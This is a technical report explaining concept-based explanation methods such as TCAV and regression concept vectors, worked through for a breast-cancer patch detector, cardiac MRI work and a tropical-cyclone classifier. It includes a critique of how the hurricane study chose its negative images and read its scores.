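# Concept-based explanations of medical and scientific machine-learning models

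## What a concept-based explanation is

A concept-based explanation describes how much a trained machine-learning model's output depends on something an expert can name, such as the size of the cell nuclei in a tissue sample or the eye of a hurricane. Such explanations are part of explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make complex models understandable to their users. Most of the work concerns neural networks, which can be very accurate on images but whose workings consist of millions of unlabelled numbers. Concept-based methods translate some of those numbers into terms that experts use.

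The running example is a tumour detector. In *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018) trained a neural network on patches, which are square pictures, 224 pixels on a side, cut from microscope slides of breast cancer patients' lymph nodes. The network estimates the probability that each patch shows tumour.

### Layers, activations and directions

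A neural network calculates in stages called layers, each made up of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the final outputs are mostly right. The tumour detector takes in 150,528 numbers (three colour values for each of 50,176 pixels) and outputs one. For a given input, each layer in between produces a list of numbers called the activation at that layer. These numbers are not labelled with meanings.

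If a layer had only two neurons, each patch would produce two numbers and could be plotted as a point on a graph. Suppose we plotted a few hundred patches, and those with small nuclei gathered at the lower left and those with large nuclei at the upper right. An arrow from the first group towards the second would be a direction in activation space that represents "larger nuclei".

Suppose each point on the sheet has a height equal to the tumour score that the rest of the network would compute from that point's two numbers. The sheet is then a hilly landscape. The gradient at any dot is an arrow that points straight uphill, and its length is the steepness of the slope. Whether larger nuclei would raise the score for a particular patch depends on the angle between the gradient and the nucleus arrow. If the gradient at the dot is (0.3, 0.1) and the nucleus arrow, drawn with length one, is (0.8,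 0.6), we multiply the matching numbers and add the results to get 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.3. At that dot, the score rises at a rate of 0.3 per unit of movement along the nucleus arrow. The result would be zero if the arrows were at right angles and negative if they pointed in opposite directions.

This number is the concept sensitivity. If h is the part of the network up to the chosen layer, g is the part after it and v is the concept's direction, then the sensitivity for an input x is S = ∇g(h(x)) · v, where ∇g is the gradient of g. S describes only a very small step along v, so an output that rises at first may level off or fall further along. Real layers have dozens to many thousands of neurons, too many to draw, but the arithmetic is the same. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same picture with "furriness" as the direction, and adds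 that a single activation lies more or less far along thousands of directions at once.

The assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction is known as the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits its current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which claimed that networks represent input features as directions in activation space. There is decent evidence for a modest version of the hypothesis. Very simple classifiers can detect many properties from activations, and researchers can often change a model's behaviour in an intended way by adding a direction to the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews this evidence and calls the hypothesis "a useful approximation that holds in some settings". This caution matters because a procedure that searches for a direction will always return one. *Interpretability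 Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the best-known concept method, points out that even a randomly chosen set of pictures produces a direction.

### What a saliency map leaves out

The more common way to explain an image model is a saliency map, a heat map of the input pixels that most influenced one prediction. The simplest kind takes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel and colours the pixel accordingly. Medical papers often use a variant called Grad-CAM, which works from a layer inside the network whose activations still keep the layout of the picture, as a stack of grids. Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis*, set out the steps. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each grid Aₖ to get a weight wₖ, adds up the weighted grids and discards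 negative values:

heat(x, y) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(x, y))

A heat map of a tumour patch might show a bright blob over a cluster of nuclei. A blob over a pen mark or a fold in the tissue would have exposed a bad model, and Innani, You and colleagues (2026) recommend heat maps for this check in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*. But the nuclei under the blob may be large, dark, irregular in outline and coarse in texture, and they also carry the tint of one laboratory's stain. The heat map doesn't show which of these features the network responds to. A network that responds to size or texture is using something pathologists use themselves, but one that responds to the tint may fail at the next hospital.

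Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues showed the same gap in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022). They took a network that estimates age from photographs of faces and computed heat maps for three people of different ages. All three maps highlighted the eye region. A finer analysis linked the youngest prediction to large irises and round eyes, and the oldest to heavy wrinkles and pronounced tear sacs, among other things. For birds, the maps nearly always marked the head or upper body, whatever the species. Their method still uses heat maps, but it produces one for each internal channel of the network and pairs it with example images of what that channel responds to. Their objection is therefore to relying on a single undifferentiated map, since location is still useful once something else identifies the property.

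The problem is clearest when a model makes a mistake. In *Global and Local Interpretability for Cardiac MRI Classification*, Clough, Oksuz and colleagues (2019) imagine a network that misclassifies a dog as a cat, with a saliency map that highlights the dog. The map is correct, but it doesn't explain why the network made the mistake.

A saliency map also covers only one image, so anyone who wants to learn about tumour patches in general has to look through many maps and form an impression. Kim and colleagues ask what one should conclude about the importance of ears to the class "cat" if the ears are brighter in one map than in another. There is no good answer, and the user cannot test the importance of ears directly with this method. Wendoloski, Sprague and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Application to Tropical Cyclone CNN*, met the same limitation with satellite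 pictures of Hurricane Michael. By the last layer, their heat maps centred on the storm's core, as a forecaster would hope, but they noted that testing for a specific physical concept requires another method.

People may also misread the maps. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with printed captions, whose accuracy varied between networks. By testing the networks on pictures without captions, they estimated whether each relied on the picture or the words. They then showed saliency maps to 50 online workers and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the model. The workers correctly identified which mattered more 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The task was artificial, with two kinds of map and no specialists, so the 52% can't be assumed to apply to pathologists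 reading tissue. It still casts doubt on the idea that heat maps are easy to interpret without further explanation. Kim and colleagues and Clough and colleagues also cite work by Adebayo and others, which found that some saliency methods give similar maps for a trained network and one with random weights.

### What counts as a concept

In this report, a concept is a property that an expert can name and recognise or measure in the data. The literature uses the term more loosely. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) compares several usages, including a definition by Poeta and colleagues that requires a concept to be important to the model's decision. That requirement is awkward because it makes "this concept has no influence" a contradiction, and this is one of the most useful results a test can give. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable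 AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) does not require importance. It defines a concept as any function that assigns each possible input a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), with values in between for partial presence.

Analysts rarely write such a function down. Kim and colleagues defined a concept with a set of example images and found that about 30 pictures from a search engine could be enough. Graziani and colleagues used measurements instead, because every nucleus has an area, so it makes little sense to call "area" present or absent.

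A concept does not have to be one of the model's outputs. Nucleus size can be a concept for the tumour detector, even though the detector outputs only "tumour" or "no tumour" and was trained without labels for nucleus size. *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework* (2025), which looks for rainfall mechanisms inside a weather model, describes this as an advantage of the approach. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) make the general point that a model can work in pixels while its explanation uses words that mean something to the reader.

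An explanation of a prediction must show that the model's output depends on the concept. Showing that the activations contain information about the concept is not enough. A simple classifier might recover nucleus size from the activations, for example, even if the network makes no use of nucleus size after encoding it in its middle layers. In the notation above, the presence of this information can be tested from h(x) alone, but testing whether the output depends on it also requires examining what g does with it.

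Some methods start by finding recurring patterns in the activations, which are at most candidate concepts until someone names them. Lee and colleagues note that a person must still look at each pattern and decide what to call it, and that a pattern may turn out to be uninterpretable.

### Kinds of explanation

A post-hoc explanation is made after training, without changing the model. A built-in explanation is part of the model's calculation. The standard example is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then computes its answer from those alone. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Weather and Climate* (2024) divides the methods used in meteorology the same way.

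Post-hoc methods are appealing largely because they save the work of building a new model. Kim and colleagues argue that people who already have an accurate model will not want to replace it with a more readable one. However, a second procedure produces the explanation, and that procedure can be wrong about the model. According to *ConceptSMILE* (2026), a study of concept explanations for retinal images, the explanation may depend strongly on which example images and which layer the analyst picks. A built-in explanation avoids this gap between explanation and model, but someone usually has to choose and label the concepts before training begins.

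Explanations also differ in how many cases they cover. Clough and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which identify the features that led to a particular image's classification, from global explanations, which identify the features that generally go with images the model assigns to a class. The sensitivity computed on the graph paper was local because it belonged to one dot. A global explanation would repeat the calculation for every tumour patch and report the share with a positive result. Kim and colleagues' method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), does this in outline.

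Local and global explanations cannot replace each other. If larger nuclei raise the model's score in 80% of tumour patches, a pathologist still does not know whether they raise it in the patch on the screen. A convincing explanation of one patch is also poor evidence of how the model will behave across the thousands of patients a hospital will use it on. Innani and colleagues find that most explanation methods in pathology are post-hoc and local, so few address questions about a whole class.

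### Why medicine and meteorology suit the approach

Both fields had standard names and measurements long before anyone trained a network on their images. Pathologists grade breast tumours with the Nottingham system, which scores how much of the tissue still forms glands, how many cells are dividing, and how much the nuclei vary in size and shape. Graziani and colleagues took their list of concepts from the last of these, nuclear pleomorphism, so they did not have to invent one.

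Cardiologists use ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves it with each beat. If the chamber holds 120 millilitres when full and 50 after contracting, the ejection fraction is 70/120, or about 58%. Software can compute it from an outline of the chamber, so a researcher can sort thousands of scans into "low" and "high" without asking a doctor to label each one. This avoids the main expense of concept methods, which is labelling.

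Forecasters sort tropical cyclones by wind speed into depressions, storms and hurricanes of categories 1 to 5. They have long judged a storm's strength from features of its cloud pattern, such as the eye. For a model that classifies these storms, the category is the output and the eye is the concept.

People in both fields also have to act on a model's output and are responsible for the consequences. Dagnaw and colleagues stress that clinicians must explain and defend their decisions to patients. Sprague, Wendoloski and Guch made a similar argument about forecasters in *Interpretable AI for Deep Learning−Based Meteorological Applications* (2019), and asked whether a network trained on storms had learned anything physically relevant.

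An established vocabulary also has drawbacks. Experts who agree on the term "necrosis" can still disagree about whether a given slide shows it, and Innani and colleagues list this disagreement as one reason concept labels are hard to obtain. Bjøru and colleagues warn that people may find an explanation more understandable when it matches what they already expected. A list of textbook concepts makes such a match more likely, yet a network that relies mostly on something outside the list can still score well on several of the listed concepts.

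### Three early cases

Graziani and colleagues studied how much measured properties of nuclei, such as area and texture, influence a network that detects breast cancer in lymph node tissue. Clough and colleagues used clinical measurements such as ejection fraction to explain a network that detects coronary artery disease from MRI scans of the beating heart, and turned these concepts back into images. Wendoloski, Sprague and their colleagues tested whether the eye of the storm affects how a network assigns tropical cyclones to intensity categories.

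All three cases date from 2018 and 2019, and the models that people want explained have changed greatly since then. The cyclone network had four convolutional layers and performed one task. In pathology, Innani and colleagues describe a shift to foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. Some convert a single patch into a list of numbers for other programs to use, while others, such as GigaPath and TITAN, combine information from an entire slide. Newer models that handle both images and text can describe a slide in a pathologist's own terms. Innani and colleagues caution that such a description mostly covers what is in the image and doesn't establish which of those things drove a particular prediction, such as how long the patient will survive.

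## Testing a yes-or-no concept in a hurricane classifier

The eye of a hurricane is a roughly circular hole in the cloud at the storm's centre, and a forecaster can usually tell from a satellite picture whether there is one. Kim and colleagues designed TCAV for yes-or-no concepts like this. In December 2018, about a year after they published it, Wendoloski and colleagues at the Aerospace Corporation presented a test of the eye concept in a network that sorts tropical cyclones by strength. They concluded that the eye is important to the network's predictions of Category 4 hurricanes but not of tropical depressions. The first conclusion is plausible but poorly supported, and the second is probably a misreading of the TCAV score.

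### How TCAV works

The analyst chooses a trained network, one of its layers, one of its output classes and a concept, and then goes through these steps:

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, and a negative set of pictures that don't. Kim and colleagues mostly used random pictures as negatives.
2. Run both sets through the network up to the chosen layer and record the activations.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.
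4. Take the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept side, and scale it to length one. This is the CAV.
5. For each picture of the chosen class, compute the gradient of the class's output at that layer and take its dot product with the CAV.
6. Count the share of pictures for which the result is positive.
7. Repeat with other negative sets, and compare the scores with what random sets of pictures produce.

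With two neurons, the classifier's boundary is a straight line on the graph. Suppose training produces the rule "concept present if 0.6a + 0.8b is greater than 5", where a and b are the two activations. The weights (0.6, 0.8) give an arrow perpendicular to the line. This arrow already has length one, so it is the CAV. In a real layer, the boundary is a flat surface in many dimensions, but the weights still give the arrow perpendicular to it.

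The sensitivity formula from the previous section carries over, with the CAV as v and gₖ as the output for class k. If Xₖ stands for the pictures of that class, the two formulas are:

Sₖ(x) = ∇gₖ(h(x)) · v

TCAV score = (number of x in Xₖ with Sₖ(x) > 0) / (number of x in Xₖ)

Kim and colleagues take gₖ to be the logit, the raw score for a class before the network converts its scores into probabilities.

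Here is the whole calculation for a class with four pictures and the CAV (0.6, 0.8):

| Gradient at the picture | Dot product with the CAV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 | 0.6 |
| (0.5, −1) | 0.3 − 0.8 | −0.5 |
| (−0.2, 0.4) | −0.12 + 0.32 | 0.2 |
| (0.3, 0.1) | 0.18 + 0.08 | 0.26 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/4. The score ignores their size. If the third gradient were a hundred times smaller, its sensitivity would be 0.002 and would still count as much as the other positive ones, although a slight change in the CAV could make it negative. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, treat this abrupt change at zero as a basic flaw of the score and propose a gradual one instead.

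### What a random direction scores

A score of 3/4 is not high in this example, because a direction unrelated to the concept gets the same score. The direction (0.8, −0.6) has nothing to do with the concept because it is at right angles to the CAV, yet three of its four sensitivities (0.8, 1.0, −0.4 and 0.18) are positive.

It is also easy to produce a meaningless CAV. The last grid of activations in the hurricane network has 10 × 10 × 256 = 25,600 numbers per picture. With so many numbers and only a hundred or so pictures, some flat boundary will separate almost any two sets perfectly, even if they don't differ in any interesting way. The classifier's accuracy is therefore meaningful only on pictures it did not train on, which is how Kim and colleagues measured it.

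To guard against chance results, researchers train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random negatives. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than the variation between runs would explain, so a score reliably below 0.5 also counts as a finding. In one layer of an image classifier, the concept "dotted" got a high score for zebras but failed this test and was discarded.

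Another version of the check uses CAVs made entirely from random pictures. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) trains each random CAV on one random set against another, then tests whether the concept's average score differs from the random average. The random average is often very close to 0.5. This is expected because swapping the two random sets reverses the CAV's direction, so a score of 0.8 becomes 0.2, and the two scores average 0.5.

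Individual random CAVs can still have scores far from the average. If the gradients for a class all point roughly the same way, almost every direction scores near 0% or near 100%, depending on whether it points more with the gradients or against them. An analyst who tries one direction and gets 87% can't tell from that score alone whether it is unusual.

### Kim and colleagues' own tests

Kim and colleagues first tested TCAV scores on the captioned pictures of cabs and cucumbers they also used to test saliency maps, because they roughly knew what the scores should be. All four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption to recognise cabs, and all had high TCAV scores for the picture concept. For cucumbers, the networks trained with more wrong captions did better on pictures without captions and had higher TCAV scores for the picture concept. This is good evidence that the method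 can work, though the concepts were much simpler than those doctors use.

For their medical test, Kim and colleagues used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a treatable form of retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes. The network takes a photograph of the back of the eye and assigns one of five grades, from 0 (no disease) to 4 (proliferative, the most severe). They report its accuracy as 85% in their conference slides. Doctors grade these photographs by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) or scars from laser treatment. Kim and colleagues tested these signs as concepts and showed the results to one medical expert.

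At grade 4, the results matched the doctors' rules, with high scores for the signs that belong to that grade and a low score for one that doesn't. At grade 1, microaneurysms scored high, as they should, but so did HMA, a broader sign typical of grade 2. Kim and colleagues linked this to the network often grading mild cases as moderate. The expert said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at grade 1.

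A high score for HMA at grade 1 doesn't by itself explain the mistakes. It means that a small step towards HMA raises the grade 1 output, which on its own would push mild cases towards the correct grade. HMA could explain the mistakes only if it raised the grade 2 output by even more, and the grade 1 score doesn't measure that. The result is still a reasonable lead for someone debugging the model.

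Kim and colleagues chose the negatives carefully, however. For the retinopathy concepts, they report using what they call relative CAVs, which use pictures of related concepts as negatives instead of random pictures. If the positives and negatives are all photographs of diseased retinas, the classifier can't separate them by learning what a retina looks like.

### The hurricane network

Wendoloski and colleagues built their network from about 14,000 satellite pictures of 71 tropical cyclones in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific during 2017 and 2018, or roughly 200 pictures per storm. The weather satellite GOES-East took the pictures in an infrared band at 11.2 micrometres, where the signal depends mainly on the temperature of the cloud tops or, where there are gaps in the cloud, of the surface below. Each picture was centred on the storm's centre of circulation.

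The network had eight classes: tropical depression, tropical storm, hurricane categories 1 to 5, and a "null" class of random regions away from any cyclone. It had four convolutional layers, which scan the picture for local patterns, and about 52.8 million adjustable weights, nearly all of them in the large layer that follows. Its accuracy on test pictures was about 90%.

Wendoloski and colleagues don't state how they divided the storms between training and testing, which affects how impressive the 90% is. They had interpolated the storm records to hourly intervals, and a hurricane looks much the same from one hour to the next. If pictures of the same storm were in both sets, the network could have done well partly by recognising storms from its training data.

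They were not trying to build a better forecasting tool, though. In their notes, they write that there is no need to replace the automated Dvorak technique, an existing way of estimating a storm's strength from its cloud pattern. In their conference abstract, Sprague and colleagues likewise write that they did not necessarily aim for the most accurate model.

For the TCAV test, the team collected more than 50 pictures showing an eye and a set of negative pictures, and trained a linear classifier on their activations. They then took a few hundred Category 4 pictures from the training set and computed the gradients at the final layer. The eye CAV scored 87% for Category 4 and 29% for tropical depressions.

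### Why the gradients point the other way

In their slides, Wendoloski and colleagues count a picture in favour of the eye when the CAV points in the *opposite* direction to the gradient, which may puzzle readers of Kim and colleagues' paper.

They use the gradient of the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. For a classifier, the usual loss is L = −log pₖ, where pₖ is the probability the network gives the correct class. This loss falls as the probability rises, so its gradient points towards a *lower* probability of the correct class. A negative dot product with the CAV therefore means that the concept raises that probability. If we flip the signs of all four gradients in the worked example, three dot products are negative instead of positive, and the score is still 3/4. Kim's own code, quoted in part in the PyTorch forum thread *Gradient of activation arrays*, follows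 the same convention.

The loss and the logit don't always agree, however. With the usual conversion of logits into probabilities, the gradient of the loss is

∇L = Σⱼ pⱼ (∇gⱼ − ∇gₖ)

where the sum runs over all the classes. What matters is how the correct class's logit moves compared with the others. Suppose the network is split evenly between Category 4 and Category 5, and a step towards "eye" raises the Category 4 logit at a rate of 1 and the Category 5 logit at a rate of 3. The loss for Category 4 then rises at a rate of 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1. Using logits, this picture counts in favour of the eye, and using the loss, it counts against it. The loss version is arguably the better question for a hurricane scale, since strong storms in neighbouring categories often all have eyes.

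It also has the drawback that the whole gradient is close to zero when the network is nearly certain of the correct class, because every other pⱼ is then close to zero. For one picture in the slides, the network gave its first choice a probability of 99.4%, which leaves 0.6% for the other seven classes. The sensitivity of such a picture will usually be tiny, and its sign will depend mostly on the second most probable class, but the test counts that sign as much as any other picture's. Networks tend to be most confident on their training pictures, and the Category 4 pictures in this test came from the training set.

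### What the eye direction may contain

The negative pictures are a bigger problem. Wendoloski and colleagues took them from the Amsterdam Library of Object Images, a collection of 110,250 colour photographs of 1,000 small objects, taken from different angles and in different lighting. All the objects are on a black background, according to *Multi-View Data Sets*, part of the documentation for ELKI, a data-mining toolkit that reuses the collection.

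So the classifier had to tell hurricanes with eyes from photographs of everyday objects. It could do this without using the eye, from cloud texture alone or from the fact that cloud fills most of the frame.

A little arithmetic shows what this does to the CAV. The simplest way to compute one is to subtract the average activation of the negatives from the average activation of the concept pictures, and Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that the common methods give very similar CAVs. With averages, the direction splits into two parts:

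(storms with eyes − objects) = (storms with eyes − storms without eyes) + (storms without eyes − objects)

The first part on the right is the eye. The second is the difference between a satellite picture of a storm and a photograph of a small object, and may well be much larger. Suppose that in a two-neuron layer the averages are (9, 3) for storms with eyes, (8, 1) for storms without and (0, 0) for objects. The direction we want is (1, 2), but we get (9, 3), which is 45 degrees off. For a picture with the gradient (1, −0.6), the dot product with (9, 3) is 7.2, so the test counts the picture as evidence that an eye raises the class's output. But the dot product with (1, 2) is −0.2, so an eye would slightly lower it.

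These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how large the second part was in the hurricane network, but the weakness is well known. TransferLab, a German applied-research group, warns in its summary of Kim and colleagues' paper that carelessly chosen negatives can turn a CAV for "male" into one for "human with suit". *Concept activation vectors* (2025), a theoretical study, calls the choice of negatives "rather arbitrary", although the score may depend on it strongly.

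The same CAV scored 87% for one class and 29% for the other, but this is only weak evidence that it contains more than "satellite picture". The network's eight probabilities always add up to one, so a step in any direction that makes some classes more likely must make others less likely. A direction with no clear meaning could easily score high for Category 4 and low for depressions. A direction that meant "thick, cold, well-organised cloud" would very likely do so, and that describes most strong hurricanes, with or without a visible eye.

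The team could easily test this by training a CAV on *random* storm pictures against the same object photographs. If that CAV also scored about 87% for Category 4, the eye would explain little of the result.

Using storms without eyes as the negative set would be better still, but those storms are mostly weaker, so the classifier might learn "strong storm" instead of "eye". The fairest comparison would be between storms of the same category, some with a clear eye and others with the eye hidden under cloud. A collection of 71 storms may not contain enough such storms.

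### Reading 87% and 29%

Wendoloski and colleagues count a concept as important if its score is above 50%, a rule they take from Kim and colleagues' paper. The slides contain no test against random CAVs. In the poster *Interpretable AI for Deep-Learning-Based Meteorological Applications*, Wendoloski and Guch (2019) add that they repeated the procedure "while varying negative images", and they call the eye "significantly important" for Category 4. They don't give the number of repeats, a p-value or any scores from random pictures.

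Repeating the procedure shows only whether the score depends on which photographs were in the negative set. If every batch comes from the same library of objects on black backgrounds, every CAV will contain the same unwanted "satellite picture" component, and the scores could agree closely but all be wrong about the eye.

Many of the few hundred Category 4 pictures show the same hurricane an hour or two apart, so they are not all independent evidence.

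The 29% score suggests that the eye counts against the tropical depression class, whereas the slides conclude that the eye is not important to the prediction. A concept that made no difference would score around 50%. Schnoor and colleagues read scores near 1, 0.5 and 0 as mainly positive, neutral and negative influence respectively, and Wenkmann and Garreau likewise treat a low score as a sign of a strong negative effect. On this reading, a step towards "eye" made the depression class less likely in about 71% of the depression pictures.

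This also makes better meteorological sense, because tropical depressions don't have eyes. If a network has learned what an eye looks like, an eye in the image should move its prediction away from "depression" and towards the hurricane categories. A score near 50% would have been more worrying. The poster repeats the 29% but leaves out the words "not important".

Even the corrected reading is tentative. Wenkmann and Garreau note that the same concept can score 70% in one run and 50% in the next because the random negatives have changed. The 29% score is about as far from the neutral point as 70% is, so it could also be due to the choice of negatives. The 87% score is further away and so less likely to be due to chance, but the object photographs affect both scores equally.

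The same slides give another reason not to make too much of the eye. Wendoloski and colleagues attacked their own network with adversarial noise, small changes to the pixels, often too faint to see, that an algorithm chooses in order to cause a mistake. The most basic attack nudges every pixel in whichever direction increases the loss. Of 123 pictures of Hurricane Michael that the network had classified correctly, it got only one right after this attack. In an example on the slides, Michael drops from Category 4 to Category 3. The team's notes suggest that the noise mostly altered the cloud-free parts of the picture. If so, the network's answer can change while the eye stays where it was. This is consistent with the 87%, because a TCAV score measures how often a tiny step towards a concept helps the prediction, not how much of the prediction rests on that concept.

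Wendoloski and colleagues call the results "obvious for this test case" and offer the study as a demonstration that users could extend to other physical features. The study demonstrates the steps, but it is a weak test of whether the method finds the truth, because it would probably have given the expected answer even if the CAV had represented "strong storm". *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework*, a later paper that applies TCAV to rainfall in a more recent kind of weather model, describes the hurricane work less cautiously, citing it as an example of identifying a weather mechanism inside a network.

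Calling the network's use of the eye a "mechanism" overstates it. The network estimates a storm's current strength from a single image. Analysts who assign the official categories often rely on the same cloud features, including the eye, especially when no aircraft has flown into the storm. A network that uses the eye has therefore learned one of the analysts' own cues. The study doesn't test whether the network has learned anything about why a storm forms an eye or whether the storm will be stronger the next day.

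## Testing a measured concept in breast cancer slides

Nucleus size varies continuously, unlike a hurricane's eye, which is either visible or not. To test nucleus size with TCAV, an analyst would have to pick a cut-off and call everything above it "large". Two almost identical patches on either side of the cut-off would go into opposite sets, and a patch barely above it would count the same as one full of enormous nuclei. Graziani points out in *Interpretability of Deep Learning for Medical Image Classification* (2021) that pathologists consider such features over their full range, and that the variation in nucleus size grows gradually from low-grade to high-grade tumours. Texture is even harder to divide into two sets, since every nucleus has some.

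In 2018, Graziani and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the measurement as a number. They replaced TCAV's classifier with a regression, which predicts a quantity instead of a category, and called the resulting direction a regression concept vector (RCV).

### From a measurement to a direction

The analyst needs a few hundred patches in which someone has measured the nuclei, and records their activations h(x) at the chosen layer. A least-squares fit then looks for the weights w and the constant w₀ that predict the measurements c with the smallest total squared error:

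Σⱼ (cⱼ − w₀ − w · h(xⱼ))²

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations a and b, and the fit gives "average nucleus area = 400 + 60a + 80b", in pixels. The predicted area rises fastest in the direction of the weights, (60, 80). Scaling this vector to length one gives the RCV, (0.6, 0.8). Moving one unit along the RCV raises the predicted area by 100 pixels.

The next step is the same as in TCAV, using the gradient of the tumour probability. For a patch with the gradient (0.02, 0.01), the concept sensitivity is 0.012 + 0.008 = 0.02, so the tumour probability rises at a rate of two percentage points per unit of activation, or per 100 pixels of predicted area. Scaling the RCV to length one obscures this link to pixels, which is a drawback because a doctor could understand "per 100 pixels" more easily than "per unit of activation".

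Least squares finds the direction that best predicts the measurement, which may not be the direction in which the activations move when nuclei grow. Suppose the first neuron responds to nucleus area plus darkness of stain, and the second to darkness alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the area, so the RCV points along (1, −1). But if the nuclei grow and the stain stays the same, only the first neuron changes, so the activation moves along (1, 0). A network with the gradient (0, −1) doesn't depend on the first neuron, and therefore doesn't depend on the area, yet its sensitivity to the RCV is positive.

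*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) mentions covariance-based estimators as a partial remedy for problems with concept vectors. In this example, if area and stain vary independently, such an estimator gives (1, 0), because only the first neuron rises and falls with the area.

### The bidirectional relevance score

TCAV counts positive sensitivities and ignores their size. Graziani and colleagues proposed the bidirectional relevance score (Br) as an alternative:

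Br = R² × (μ / σ)

Here μ is the mean of the sensitivities over the tested patches and σ is their standard deviation. R² measures how well the regression fits, and is 1 if it predicts every measurement exactly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average. The sign of Br shows whether more of the concept raises (positive) or lowers (negative) the tumour probability on average.

With an R² of 0.6, a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.04, Br is 0.6 × (0.02 / 0.04) = 0.3. The analyst then divides every concept's Br by the largest absolute value among them, so that the scores lie between −1 and 1. If another concept had a Br of −0.6, the two final scores would be 0.5 and −1.

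Br depends less on the size of the sensitivities than it seems to. If every sensitivity in the example were a hundred times smaller, the mean would be 0.0002 and the deviation 0.0004, and Br would still be 0.3. Large sensitivities count for more than small ones within a concept, but across concepts Br reflects how consistent the effects are rather than how strong. A concept with a tiny, steady effect can therefore score higher than one with a large, variable effect.

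### Six measurements of nuclei

The tumour detector was a ResNet101, a standard 101-layer image network. Graziani and colleagues started from a version trained on everyday photographs and trained it further on more than 40,000 patches from Camelyon16 and Camelyon17, two public collections of lymph node slides. They normalised the stain and randomly varied the colours during training to reduce differences between hospitals. The detector reached 92.4% accuracy on validation patches.

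Nobody had outlined the nuclei in the Camelyon slides, so the measurements came from another dataset with more than 21,000 hand-outlined nuclei from several organs. The team cut 300 patches from that dataset's breast slides. The patches had no tumour labels, but the method doesn't need them. The RCVs come from this breast tissue, while the sensitivities come from 300 lymph node patches. The method assumes that "larger nuclei" is the same direction in both tissues.

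The team averaged six measurements over the nuclei in each patch. The last column of the table gives the ordinary correlation between each measurement and the network's tumour probability on the 300 breast patches.

| Measurement | What it measures | Correlation with tumour probability |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Number of pixels inside the outline | 0.28 |
| Eccentricity | Elongation: 0 for a circle, close to 1 for a long, thin shape | −0.15 |
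| Euler number | Number of separate pieces minus number of holes | 0.15 |
| Contrast | Average squared difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels | 0.41 |
| Angular second moment (ASM) | Uniformity: high if a few pairs of brightness values account for most neighbours | −0.19 |
| Texture correlation | How well a pixel's brightness predicts its neighbour's | −0.30 |

A speckled nucleus has high contrast and low texture correlation, and a smoothly shaded one has the reverse.

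Four of the measurements fitted reasonably well from the early layers onwards, but eccentricity and the Euler number did not fit in any layer. The Euler number probably failed because a solid nucleus is one piece with no holes, so the value is nearly always 1 and there is almost no variation to predict. Eccentricity does vary, but other work has also found shape hard to predict. *Same Encoder, Different Winner* (2026) describes the same kind of regression on current networks for microscope images of cells. Texture and brightness were the easiest measurements to predict, with median correlations between predicted and true values of 0.28 to 0.68, while shape measurements reached only 0.02 to 0.34.

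On the lymph node patches, contrast had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25, so more speckle pushed the network towards "tumour". Texture correlation had a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1, so smoother shading pushed the network away from "tumour".

The results for contrast and texture correlation are essentially one finding, because contrast = 2s²(1 − r), where s² is the variance of brightness among the pixels and r is the texture correlation. For nuclei with the same variance in brightness, a higher texture correlation always means lower contrast, so it makes sense that the two have opposite effects.

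The −1 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the scaling always gives one concept a score of 1 or −1, even if none of them matters much. Adding a concept with a raw score five times the current maximum would shrink all the published scores to a fifth, although the network would be the same. Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Concept attribution*, suggest that a score near 1 or −1 counts as large if the list of concepts is reasonably long, but one concept would still score 1 or −1 in a long list of weak concepts.

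### The Euler number as a test case

The network had not learned the Euler number, so the RCV for that concept was probably a random direction, and a test based on a good score should reject it. Graziani and colleagues computed each score 30 times and ran the usual t-test at a significance level of 0.01, with 0 as the neutral value for Br. The Euler number passed the TCAV test (p = 0.01) but failed the Br test (p = 1.0). For eccentricity, the p-values were 0.02 for TCAV and 0.30 for Br.

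This is only a small point in favour of Br, because the Euler number's TCAV result is exactly on the threshold, and Br excludes the concept largely because its formula multiplies by R², which is about zero here. Dropping every concept with a poor fit before computing TCAV scores would give the same protection, and Graziani and colleagues excluded both shape measurements before comparing the scores in their 2020 paper.

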